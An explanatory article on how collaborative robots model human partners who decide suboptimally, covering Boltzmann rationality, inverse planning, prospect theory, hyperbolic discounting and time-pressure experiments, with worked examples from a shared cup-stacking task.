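# How robots model human partners who do not decide optimally: cognitive biases, time pressure and bounded rationality

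## What a robot's model of its human partner is for

A robot that works beside a person needs to predict what the person will do next, and most such robots rely on a simple mathematical model of human choice. Suppose a robot arm and a person are stacking cups into a tower at the same table. They can build a tower that goes up quickly but often falls over, or one that takes longer but stays up. The person chooses a cup based on which tower they want to build, and the arm has to start moving before it is obvious which one that is. If both reach for the same cup, they get in each other's way and the arm has to undo its move. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) studied this situation with people and a real robot arm in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*.

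A robot's human model is the part of its software that assigns a probability to each action its partner might take next. At the cup table, the robot uses this model in three ways. It predicts the person's next action, such as reaching for the left-hand cup. It infers the person's goal, here which tower they have chosen, from the actions they have already taken. It also uses the prediction and the goal to plan its own move, so that it picks up a cup that the person does not want now but that the tower will need. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that runs from goals to actions a forward model and one that runs from actions to goals an inverse model. An inverse model usually contains a forward model, so an error about how people choose also affects the robot's estimate of what they want.

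A wrong prediction can do more harm in driving than in the task with cups. Kwon and colleagues also describe a self-driving car that waits to turn left across traffic while an oncoming driver approaches a yellow light. If the car's software predicts that the driver will brake, but the driver speeds up, the cars collide. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) lists other settings where researchers build such predictions into robots: handing over objects, sharing a workspace, steering a device jointly with its user, and moving through a crowd.

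### Expected utility and the rational partner

The simplest human model has the person always choose the best option. To make that precise, economists give each outcome a number, its utility, which measures how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + …

The rational-choice model assumes that a person takes the action with the highest expected utility. Ho and Griffiths explain that this appeals to engineers because, once the utilities are known, the model predicts what the person will do in any new situation, and because it uses the same mathematics as robot design. They also say the assumption is false. Since the 1970s, psychologists have documented choices that break the model's rules.

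In robotics, a state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as where the cups and hands are. An action moves the world from one state to another, and a reward is the number that scores the result. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Often neither the human nor the robot can see the whole state. The driver at the yellow light does not know when it will turn red, and the waiting car cannot observe the driver's intentions. Engineers call such tasks partially observable, and the value of an action in them is an average over the states that might be the true one.

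### The noisily rational model

People slip, hurry and lose track, so a model that gives the best action a probability of 100% fails at the first mistake. The usual repair is the noisily rational model, also called Boltzmann rationality or softmax choice. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [sum of exp(β × V(b)) over all available actions b]

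V(a) is the value of action a, normally its expected utility or expected reward. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely, and in the limit the model becomes the rational-choice model.

The formula began in psychology. In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed that each option has a positive weight, and that a person picks an option with probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight of all the options. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) shows that when each weight is written as the exponential of a utility, Luce's rule becomes the logit model that economists fit to survey and market data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives another way to derive the formula,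 in which a person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks the option that looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities are exactly exponential.

Under Luce's rule, the odds between two options cannot depend on what else is available. Suppose a person can reach around a bowl on the left or on the right, and the two movements are equally good. The model gives each a probability of 50%. If a second leftward movement is added, a centimetre away from the first and just as good, each of the three gets a third. The model now puts the chance of going left at two thirds, although nothing about the person has changed. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one fix, in which the person first picks a kind of movement and then a particular movement of that kind.

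Two later lines of work brought the formula to goals and to sequences of actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, used it to explain how people read each other's intentions. Inverse planning means working back from observed actions to the goals, beliefs or biases that would explain them. In their version a forward model supplies the probability of the observed actions under each possible goal, and Bayes' rule turns those into a probability for each goal:

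P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

At the cup table, suppose the arm starts with even odds on the two towers. Its human model gives a person an 80% chance of reaching left first if they want the stable tower, and a 30% chance if they want the fast one. The person reaches left, so the arm raises its probability for the stable tower from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or about 73%. That increase comes entirely from the 80% and 30% estimates, so if people do not choose that way, the arm becomes more confident for no good reason.

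Baker and colleagues tested their account with 16 volunteers, who watched dots move through simple mazes and rated which of three marked goals each dot was heading for. A version in which goals could change along the way matched the ratings best. A version with one fixed goal could explain a detour only as noise (a low β). The experiment is good evidence about how people interpret others, but it did not measure how people themselves choose, which a robot needs to know.

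The other line is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, introduced by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). Inverse reinforcement learning applies inverse planning to rewards, using recorded behaviour to find the reward function that the person seems to be pursuing. But infinitely many reward functions explain the same behaviour. If every outcome is worth zero, for instance, then anything the person does is optimal. Their method looks for a distribution over whole paths that matches the recorded behaviour on chosen features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and otherwise favours no path over another. In this distribution, a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still covers the method.

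The noisily rational model has lasted for practical reasons. It has one parameter, which many applications set to a fixed value. Because its predictions come mostly from the shape of the formula, it can make them in new situations without a large set of recorded actions, whereas Kwon and colleagues note that models learned from data tend to need a lot of it. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the formula has a closed form, so a computer can calculate directly how to adjust the values to fit the observed choices. They call the noisily rational model the most widely used in their field, the training of AI systems on human judgements, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls it the standard model of human decision-making there.

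### Why the worse option never comes first

A person must choose between 100 dollars for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 130 dollars and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 130 = 104 dollars on average, so a robot that measures value in dollars ranks it first. With β set to 0.1 per dollar, the 4-dollar difference makes the odds in favour of the gamble exp(0.1 × 4), about 1.5 to 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose it with a probability of roughly 60%.

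Most people, as Kwon and colleagues report, take the certain 100 dollars. No setting of β reproduces that. With two options the probability of the one with the lower value is

P(worse) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × difference in value))

The difference is positive, and β is zero or more, so the exponential is at least 1 and the probability is at most one half.

| β (per dollar) | Gamble, worth 104 on average | Certain 100 |
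|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 51% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 98% | 2% |

If seven people in ten take the certain money, the best a fitting procedure can do is lower β to zero and predict a coin toss. But at β = 0 the model also predicts that people choose 100 dollars for certain as often as 130 dollars for certain. A negative β would be worse. At −0.1 the model gives the certain 100 dollars a 60% chance against the gamble, but it also predicts that people choose a certain 100 dollars over a certain 130 dollars about 95% of the time. Adding noise does not help either. Kaufmann and colleagues mention a variant in which the person follows the formula nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random, but it also never gives the better option a probability below one half.

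Dollars may be the wrong scale for the robot's model. If a second hundred dollars matters less to a person than the first, the certain $100 may have the higher expected utility, and the model will then rank it first. For instance, if utility is the square root of the money, the certain sum scores 10 and the gamble about 9.1. The weakness therefore concerns the values the robot uses, not money as such. To correct those values, the robot needs the right utility curve for this person and this kind of choice. Cumulative prospect theory, the alternative that Kwon and colleagues gave their robot, transforms the probabilities as well as the amounts.

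Human errors can be random or systematic. A person who means to take the left cup but sometimes knocks the right one makes random errors, and the intended action remains the best single prediction. A person who overrates the chance that the tower will fall makes a systematic error, a departure from the best choice that recurs in the same direction. If that person builds the safe tower seven times out of ten when the fast one has the higher expected score, an arm that always prepares for the fast tower will be wrong seven times out of ten, however many towers they build. β can describe how random a person's choices are but not the direction of a systematic error. A beginner's errors also change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that Boltzmann rationality models only a failure to optimise, not learning or exploration.

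### Longer horizons

Choosing between 100 dollars and the gamble takes one decision. Building a tower or driving across a city takes many, and each one changes what is possible later. The horizon of a model or task is the number of successive decisions it covers. For a horizon longer than one, V(a) has to include the immediate reward plus the expected value of everything that follows. The Stanford AI Lab calls this extension straightforward in its plain-language account of the work by Kwon and colleagues.

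The exponential rule can be applied to whole routes or to each turn separately, and the predictions differ. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and split later. Applied to whole routes, the rule gives each a probability of one third. Applied to each turn, it gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. Ziebart and colleagues recorded the trips of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, fitted both versions to some of the trips, and compared them on 7,403 others, with the start and destination given. The most likely route under the whole-route version shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 77.3% for the turn-by-turn version and 72.4% for predicting the fastest route.

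So the noisily rational model can work well over long horizons, at least for professionals in a city they know. But the reward in that study came from the drivers' own behaviour. If all the drivers had overrated motorways, the method would have recorded a preference for motorways, and its predictions would have been just as good.

Assigning V(a) correctly is also much harder over a long horizon, because the person has to work out consequences many steps ahead. A partner who looks only two steps ahead in a ten-step task will make the same tempting mistake every time, and no one-step experiment could reveal this systematic error.

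### Bounded rationality

The economist Herbert Simon raised this objection in 1955. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what the classical theory requires of a person: a definite payoff for every possible outcome, a complete ranking of those payoffs, and knowledge of the outcomes or their probabilities. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. He estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for a clearly won position, and then checking the opponent's replies, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than a hundred.

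Decision making limited by a person's time, information and computing power is now called bounded rationality. According to Competition Policy International's introduction to a reprint of the 1955 paper, the term dates to Simon's 1957 book *Models of Man*. His best-known example is satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone selling a house decides that 15,000 dollars is an acceptable price and has to answer each offer before the next one comes. If an offer of 16,000 arrives on Monday, the seller takes it, even if another buyer would have offered 25,000 on Tuesday.

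The order of the offers decides the outcome for this seller, and that is the important point for a robot. If the two days were reversed, the house would sell for 25,000. A noisily rational model that includes both prices as options gives the same probabilities in either order. A partner at the cup table who grabs the first acceptable cup behaves like the seller, and predicting that grab would require knowing where the person looked first and what the person counts as good enough.

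In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) conceded that the classical theory lets a theorist predict behaviour from a description of the environment alone. Theories of bounded rationality are less simple, but they assume far less about what people know and can compute. He also teased economists for insisting that businessmen maximise while settling for a good-enough theory in their own work. Roboticists who use the noisily rational model are also satisficing, and whether the model is good enough depends on the task.

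Psychologists and economists have measured choices under risk, delay and time pressure in the laboratory, and theorists have tried to derive the errors in these choices from limited mental resources. Roboticists have tested richer human models on simulated people, in cooperative computer games and, less often, with physical robots. Large records of human decisions provide further evidence. Most tests that involve a robot cover a single decision or a short series, with few participants or simulated ones.

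## Laboratory choices under risk and delay

A curved utility function can explain why most people take a certain 100 dollars over an 80% chance of 130, but it cannot explain every pair of choices. The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. A person first chooses between 100 million francs for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of 100 million, a 10% chance of 500 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of 100 million and a 10% chance of 500 million. Many people take the certain 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second.

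That combination violates expected utility theory. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of 100 million removed from both options, and removing the same chance from both should not change which is better.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tried a version with smaller sums on 72 people. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) reports that 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the psychologists removed the 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. The money was hypothetical, but the sums were close to a typical family's monthly income.

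This result also rules out the noisily rational model, whatever utility curve it uses. If nothing has a utility of zero, the safer option leads the riskier one in both choices by exactly the same amount:

0.34 × u(2,400) − 0.33 × u(2,500)

The model's predictions depend only on that difference and on β, so it predicts the same split in both choices. But 82% of participants took the safer option in the first choice and 17% in the second.

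Professionals make the same choices. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index instead of on stated odds. In the first problem, 68% took a sure 25,000 dollars. In the second, 77% chose the less likely 75,000 dollars. 53% of the managers chose both, a combination that violates expected utility theory.

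The 1979 paper contains many more problems of this kind. Some of the main ones are below, with amounts again in Israeli pounds.

| Option A | Option B | Chose A | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 80% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 35% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Losing 3,000 for certain | 92% | 8% |
| 45% chance of 6,000 | 90% chance of 3,000 | 14% | 86% |
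| 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 5 for certain | 72% | 28% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | Losing 5 for certain | 17% | 83% |

People were cautious about likely gains and took risks to avoid likely losses. But when the chances were tiny, they took risks for gains, much like buying a lottery ticket, and were cautious about losses, much like buying insurance.

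People's choices also depended on the starting point. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 pounds and then to choose between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000. In that group, 84% took the certain 500. A second group imagined receiving 2,000 pounds and chose between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final outcomes, either 1,500 pounds for certain or an equal chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000.

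These samples were small, mostly students and university staff. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with the sums converted to current local money. Of the 16 problems that had a clear majority in 1979, 15 had a majority on the same side in the pooled data, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems also replicated. But within individual countries, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. The switch from caution over gains to risk-taking over losses was the least reliable finding, and one comparison that tests it replicated in only 16% of the countries.

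The only problem that failed to replicate was the choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, where people now split almost evenly. Noise can explain part of that. Both probabilities are a quarter of those in the first row of the table, so the difference in expected utility is also a quarter as large. If 80% of people take the certain 3,000, a noisily rational model with a suitable utility curve predicts that about 59% will take the 25% chance of 3,000. The figure was 35% in 1979 and 49% in the replication. So this pair is now weaker evidence against the noisily rational model than the Allais pair, for which the model predicts the same split in both problems.

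### Cumulative prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain these patterns, and in 1992 they revised it into cumulative prospect theory, the version Kwon and colleagues later used in their robot. Like expected utility, cumulative prospect theory is a weighted sum, but it changes both the values and the weights.

The value of an outcome depends on how far it lies above or below a reference point, which is often what the person has now:

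v(x) = x^α for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^ρ for losses (x < 0)

The exponents α and ρ are normally below 1, so each extra dollar counts for less the further it is from the reference point. The loss-aversion coefficient λ measures how much more a loss counts than a gain of the same size.

The theory also replaces each probability p with a distorted one, using one curve for gains and another for losses:

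w⁺(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

w⁻(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ)

When γ and δ equal 1, nothing changes. Below 1, the curves raise small probabilities and lower moderate and large ones.

To estimate these numbers, Tversky and Kahneman paid 25 graduate students a flat fee for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed each student a gamble next to a list of seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the sum at which the student switched. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses. The other medians were 2.25 for λ, 0.61 for γ and 0.69 for δ. With γ at 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%, a 50% chance as 42% and a 90% chance as 71%.

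When a gamble has several outcomes, distorting each probability separately leads to absurd results. Suppose a prize is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 81 to 100. Each of the 20 outcomes has a 5% chance, which the model treats as 13%, so the weights add up to about 2.6. The model would then predict that people prefer this gamble to a certain 200 dollars.

The 1992 theory avoids this by ranking the outcomes. For gains, the weight of an outcome is the distorted probability of doing at least that well minus the distorted probability of doing strictly better. The calculation for losses is the same, but uses the probabilities of doing at least that badly and of doing strictly worse.

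Tversky and Kahneman illustrate this with a die. If the player rolls an even number, the player wins that many dollars, and if the number is odd, the player loses that many. Every outcome has a probability of 1/6, or 0.167, and the game pays 50 cents on average. The median parameters give these results:

| Outcome | Rule for the weight | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | w⁺(1/6) | 0.239 | 4.84 | 1.16 |
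| +4 | w⁺(2/6) − w⁺(1/6) | 0.097 | 3.39 | 0.33 |
| +2 | w⁺(3/6) − w⁺(2/6) | 0.085 | 1.84 | 0.16 |
| −1 | w⁻(3/6) − w⁻(2/6) | 0.105 | −2.25 | −0.24 |
| −3 | w⁻(2/6) − w⁻(1/6) | 0.119 | −5.92 | −0.70 |
| −5 | w⁻(1/6) | 0.231 | −9.27 | −2.14 |

The total is about −1.4, so the model predicts that people will refuse a game that would make them money on average. The two extreme outcomes get more weight than their probability, and the four in between get less. In a game with both gains and losses, the weights need not add up to 1, and here they add up to about 0.87. Kwon and colleagues rescale them to sum to 1.

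In the choice between a certain 100 dollars and an 80% chance of 130, the certain 100 has a value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The 130-dollar prize has a value of 130^0.88, or about 72.5, but the model weights the 80% chance as 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 72.5, or about 44. The model therefore ranks the certain 100 first, as most people do. Nearly all of this preference comes from the distorted probability. With the true 80%, the gamble would score 58.0 and be narrowly ahead. By this calculation, the prize would have to rise to about 176 dollars before the typical person took the gamble.

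A robot can turn these scores into a human model by putting them into the noisily rational formula in place of expected rewards. With β at 0.1 per unit of value, the predicted probability that a person chooses the certain 100 is 79%, up from 40% with average winnings.

The prediction reverses for losses. The model scores a certain loss of 100 dollars at −129.5 and an 80% chance of losing 130 dollars at about −109, so it predicts that a person will choose the gamble, even though the gamble's average loss is larger. In the 1992 experiment, 22 of the 25 students showed the whole fourfold pattern, avoiding risk when facing likely gains or unlikely losses and taking risks when facing unlikely gains or likely losses.

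Individual answers were much less orderly than the medians. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of the gambles in a later session, the correlation between the students' first and second answers averaged only 0.55. Students who were unusually cautious about gains were also not reliably cautious about losses. A robot that has seen only a handful of a new partner's choices is therefore unlikely to estimate that person's five parameters well, and will probably have to start from averages.

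Estimates of average loss aversion differ between meta-analyses. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, combined 607 published estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.96, with a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.10. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, refitted the theory to raw choices from earlier experiments and got 1.31. The die game's score is about −1.0 with the first value and −0.15, close to indifference, with the second. A robot's designer can therefore be fairly confident that people weigh losses more than gains on average, but much less confident about the size of the difference.

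### Rewards that arrive later

People also reverse their preferences when rewards are delayed. The standard economic model is exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by the same factor. Under this model, someone who prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow also prefers 100 dollars in 30 days to 110 in 31 days, because the larger reward comes one day later in both cases.

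Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward that arrives after d days keeps this fraction of its value:

1 / (1 + k × d)

The psychologist James Mazur fitted this curve to pigeons' choices between food rewards in 1987, and psychologists have since used it widely for people. It falls steeply at first and then flattens, and the constant k sets how steeply. With k at 0.2 per day, the two choices come out differently:

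| Choice | Value of 100 dollars | Value of 110 dollars | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 110 tomorrow | 100.0 | 91.7 | Take 100 |
| 100 in 30 days or 110 in 31 | 14.3 | 15.3 | Wait for 110 |

Someone with this curve plans to wait for the 110 dollars but switches to the 100 when it is less than five days away. *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward* (Kirby and Herrnstein, 1995) reports such switches in 34 of 36 participants choosing between real rewards.

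A k of 0.2 is extreme, however. It makes 100 dollars in a month worth only 14 dollars today. Estimates for adults are often nearer 0.01 per day, and at that rate 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 109 now, so the person waits. Economists often prefer a model that multiplies the value of everything that is not immediate by a fixed factor b, on top of ordinary discounting. With b at 0.82, the 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 90 now, and the person takes the 100. If both payments are moved a month later, b applies to both and cancels out, so the person prefers the 110.

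The figure of 0.82 is the average for money in *Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias*, a meta-analysis by Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) of 81 estimates from 62 papers. They also found signs that studies with strong present bias were more likely to be published, and correcting for this raised the overall average to 0.87. In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) analysed only experiments in which people divide a budget between two dates, and found averages of around 0.95 to 0.97. If b is 0.96, 110 dollars tomorrow is worth about 106 now and the reversal disappears. On present evidence, whether the average person would switch in this example depends on the method used to measure b.

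Someone who works beside a robot usually trades effort and time, not money. For rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues found a lower average of 0.66, which means a stronger bias towards the present, though the interval is wide, from 0.51 to 0.85. This estimate gives reason to expect a person to put off a tedious step, such as sorting the cups before building, more often than they planned to, but it is too imprecise to predict when.

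### Odds learned from experience

In nearly all of these risk experiments, people read the odds. *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared this with learning the odds by trial. One group of students read a description of each gamble. The other group saw two unlabelled buttons on a screen, one for each option, and each press produced a random outcome from that option. They could press the buttons as often as they liked before making one choice that counted.

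One problem offered an 80% chance of 4 or a certain 3, the same proportions as the 4,000-or-3,000 choice in the table. The gamble was chosen by 36% of those who read the odds and 88% of those who learned by pressing the buttons. In another problem, the options were a 10% chance of 32 or a certain 3, and 48% of those who read the odds gambled, compared with 20% of those who learned by trial. Both differences make sense if people who learn by trial give too little weight to the rarer outcome, which is getting nothing in the first problem and winning 32 in the second.

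Small samples are part of the explanation. The typical student pressed the buttons about 15 times, or seven or eight times per option. An outcome with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven tries almost half the time (0.9^7 is 0.48), so many of the students never saw it. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) reviewed more than 70,000 such choices in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description–Experience Gap*. They concluded that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but some of it remained even when people had seen the outcomes in proportion to their true probabilities.

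This is a serious problem for a robot that uses the 1992 parameters, because people mostly learn about a robot by working with it. Suppose an arm drops one cup in twenty. For a person who has read that figure, the median δ gives the 5% chance of a drop a weight of about 11%, so the model predicts extra caution. But about 60% of people who start working with the arm without reading the figure will see no drop in their first ten handovers, and they are likely to behave as if the arm never drops anything. For them, the robot would adjust its prediction in the wrong direction. A better human model would track which failures each partner has seen.

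### Risk or complexity

Researchers also disagree about why people make these choices. Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that much of the pattern comes from the difficulty of working out what a gamble is worth and has little to do with how people feel about risk.

To separate the two, Oprea described each gamble as a set of 100 boxes with money in them. In one example, 90 boxes hold 25 dollars each and 10 are empty. In the lottery version, a computer opens one box at random and pays what is inside. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, the payment is the average over all the boxes, here 22.50 dollars for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so valuing this one at any other amount is a mistake.

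People made that mistake in the direction prospect theory describes. In the main experiment, 184 online participants each valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors. On average, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. Participants who showed the pattern more strongly in one version tended to show it more strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% of participants showed it in the lotteries but not in the mirrors.

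Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median person valued mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. In a post on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

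He also showed how careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who picks at random from a list of prices between 0 and 25 dollars will choose about 12.50 on average. That is far too much for a 10% chance of 25 dollars, which is worth 2.50, and far too little for a 90% chance, which is worth 22.50. People who answer carelessly about lotteries will also answer carelessly about mirrors, which could produce the correlation.

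Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach the task and error rates fell sharply as people went through them. Even among people who made no errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated clearly in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three quarters of the deviations went that way, and valuations of lotteries and mirrors remained correlated. Oprea argues that the median hides this because it happens to fall among the people who valued the mirrors exactly right.

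Both sides describe the same data correctly. Many of the people who understood the questions valued mirrors correctly, and most of the rest erred in the same direction. But by the blog's count, 12% of those who answered the questions without error still gave incoherent answers, so removing people who failed the questions does not remove everyone who was careless. New experiments are more useful than further reanalysis. A choice between two options is a cleaner test, because random answers pull the result towards 50% and cannot create a majority. The first results conflicted. Oprea cites a follow-up by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose nearly the same way in both versions, while Simonsohn's post reports large differences in an experiment by George Wu, a co-author of the critique.

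The largest study so far supports the critics. In *When Are Decisions Improvable*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) collected about 74,000 decisions from more than 4,000 people. They asked participants whether each task involved risk, and in some versions of the riskless tasks they highlighted that there was none. Small-stakes caution and the switch between the 80% and 20% problems were strong in the risky tasks, but much weaker in the riskless tasks once people understood that there was no risk. This is good evidence that confusion produced much of the similarity between risky and riskless choices, at least for those two patterns. The analysis concentrated on these patterns, so it provides less evidence about people's fondness for long shots or about loss aversion.

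Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes its implications. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky never presented the patterns as rational and derived them from general features of perception that also apply without risk. On this view, complexity helps explain prospect theory rather than replacing it. In a short reply to Data Colada, Oprea denies that his paper rejects prospect theory.

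A robot that only has to predict the next choice in a familiar task can use the same formula whichever explanation is right, but the cause matters when the task or the display changes. If people avoid the fast tower because its average score is hard to work out, showing them that score should change what they do, and the robot should expect the change. If they dislike the risk itself, seeing the score will make little difference. The cause also affects how the robot should help. A robot that treats caution as a miscalculation will push its partner towards the fast tower, which is wrong if the partner prefers the safe one.

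### From stated gambles to a shared task

A person stacking cups isn't told the odds and has to judge how likely the tower is to fall, a judgement that depends partly on their own skill. Tversky and Kahneman note that people's willingness to bet depends on the source of the uncertainty, and that people often prefer to bet on something they know well even when the odds are vague. An 80% chance may therefore carry a different weight when it depends on the person's own steadiness than when it is stated in a gamble. The person may also face a deadline, while the students in the 1992 study could take their time.

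The reference point is a bigger difficulty. In the laboratory the experimenter largely sets it by labelling each amount a gain or a loss, but in a real task the robot has to guess it. Suppose the stable tower earns 100 points for certain, and the fast one earns 130 points with a probability of 80% and otherwise nothing. If the person's reference point is zero, the median parameters give 57.5 for the stable tower and 44 for the fast one. But a person who built the fast tower last time may regard 130 as normal. The stable tower is then a certain loss of 30, which scores about −45, and the fast tower is a 20% chance of losing 130, which scores about −42. Changing only the reference point has changed the model's prediction from the stable tower to the fast one.

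The odds in the cup task also depend on the robot, unlike in a stated gamble, where the chance of winning stays the same whatever the person believes about the machine running the experiment. The fast tower may stand only if the arm brings the right cup at the right moment. A person who picks the stable tower may dislike risk or may have noticed that the arm is slow. In the second case, a faster arm would change the choice.

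## Laboratory choices under time pressure

A person stacking cups beside a robot arm may have to choose within a few seconds. Under that pressure, they might make more random errors, which a robot could represent by lowering β. They might also become more or less willing to take risks, which would call for a different utility curve. Or they might stop weighing everything they know and follow a simpler rule, such as avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome, in which case the robot would need a different formula.

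### Risk attitudes and random errors

Ben Zur and Breznitz (1981), in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*, asked 36 people to choose between pairs of gambles with the same average payoff but different spreads, within 8, 16 or 32 seconds. People looked up the amounts and probabilities one at a time, so the experimenters could see what they were attending to. With 8 seconds, people took fewer risks than with 16 or 32, and they spent more of their time looking at the size and probability of losses. With 32 seconds, they preferred to look at what they could win.

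Later experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people take more or fewer risks. Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2013), in *Tempus fugit*, found that it had no effect on choices between gains but made people more cautious about losses. Wegier and Spaniol (2015) also found more caution about losses when people read the odds, but no effect on risk taking when people learned the odds by trial, as they usually do with a robot. Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, in *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, combined 213 effects from 83 papers and looked for conditions that might explain the disagreement, such as the kind of time limit and the severity of the possible losses.

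Most of these studies count risky choices, which mixes risk attitude with random error. Suppose a person takes the riskier gamble 40% of the time at leisure and 45% of the time when hurried. They may like risk more when hurried, or they may be choosing more randomly, which pushes any percentage towards 50%. To tell these apart, an experimenter needs to offer both good and bad risky gambles. Someone who has come to like risk will take more of both, whereas someone who is choosing more randomly will take more of the bad ones and fewer of the good ones.

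Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021), in *Distinguishing three effects of time pressure on risk taking*, designed their experiments around this difference. In the first experiment, 43 people made 120 choices with a limit of 2 seconds and the same 120 with a limit of 30. In a pilot, people had needed about 1.8 seconds to say which of two certain sums was larger, so 2 seconds left almost no time to think. The share of risky choices rose from 36% under the long limit to 40% under the short one. But the choices also depended less on which gamble was better, as we would expect if people made more random errors. They then fitted a model with one number for risk attitude and another for randomness. Risk attitude hardly changed, while randomness rose from 0.15 to 0.32. The randomness number works like the inverse of β, so the 2-second limit cut β by about half.

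In the second experiment, 60 people had a time limit based on their speed in practice. The limit averaged about 4 seconds, and β fell by about 28%. Some pairs now contained a gamble that was better regardless of the person's attitude to risk. When the worse gamble was the riskier one, people chose it 3% of the time without time pressure and 10% with it. When the worse gamble was the safer one, they chose it 17% of the time without time pressure and 22% with it. A change in risk attitude cannot explain why errors rose in both cases.

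Some people also seemed to switch to a simpler rule. The estimated share using one rose from 4% to 23% in the first experiment and from 21% to 38% in the second, although the second increase was not statistically clear. The most common simple rule was to choose the gamble with the better worst outcome. Since that is usually the safer gamble, a person who follows this rule looks cautious without having any particular attitude to risk. The attention to losses that Ben Zur and Breznitz recorded is consistent with this explanation.

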